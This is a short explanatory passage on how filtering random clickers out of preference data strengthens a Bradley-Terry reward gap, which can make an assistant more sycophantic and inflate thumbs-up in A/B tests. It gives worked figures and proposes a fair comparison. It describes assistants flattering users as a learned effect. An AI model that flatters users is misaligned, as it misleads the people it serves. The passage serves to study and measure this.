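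Testing this in a product would take some care, because filtering users also changes the strength of the whole signal. Suppose 70% of attentive users prefer a flattering answer, and a quarter of all users click at random. The flattering answer gets 65% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points higher. If the filter correctly removes the random clickers, the gap grows to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points, which has the same effect on flattery as raising the signal's weight by 37%.

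A developer who adds such a filter without changing the signal's weight could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic, even though the data is cleaner. The assistant could also get more thumbs-up in an A/B test, which would look like proof that the filter had found better feedback. To separate the effect of cleaner data from that of a stronger signal, the developer would have to lower the signal's weight until the average score gap matched that of the unfiltered version, and compare the two assistants on a measure other than thumbs ratings.
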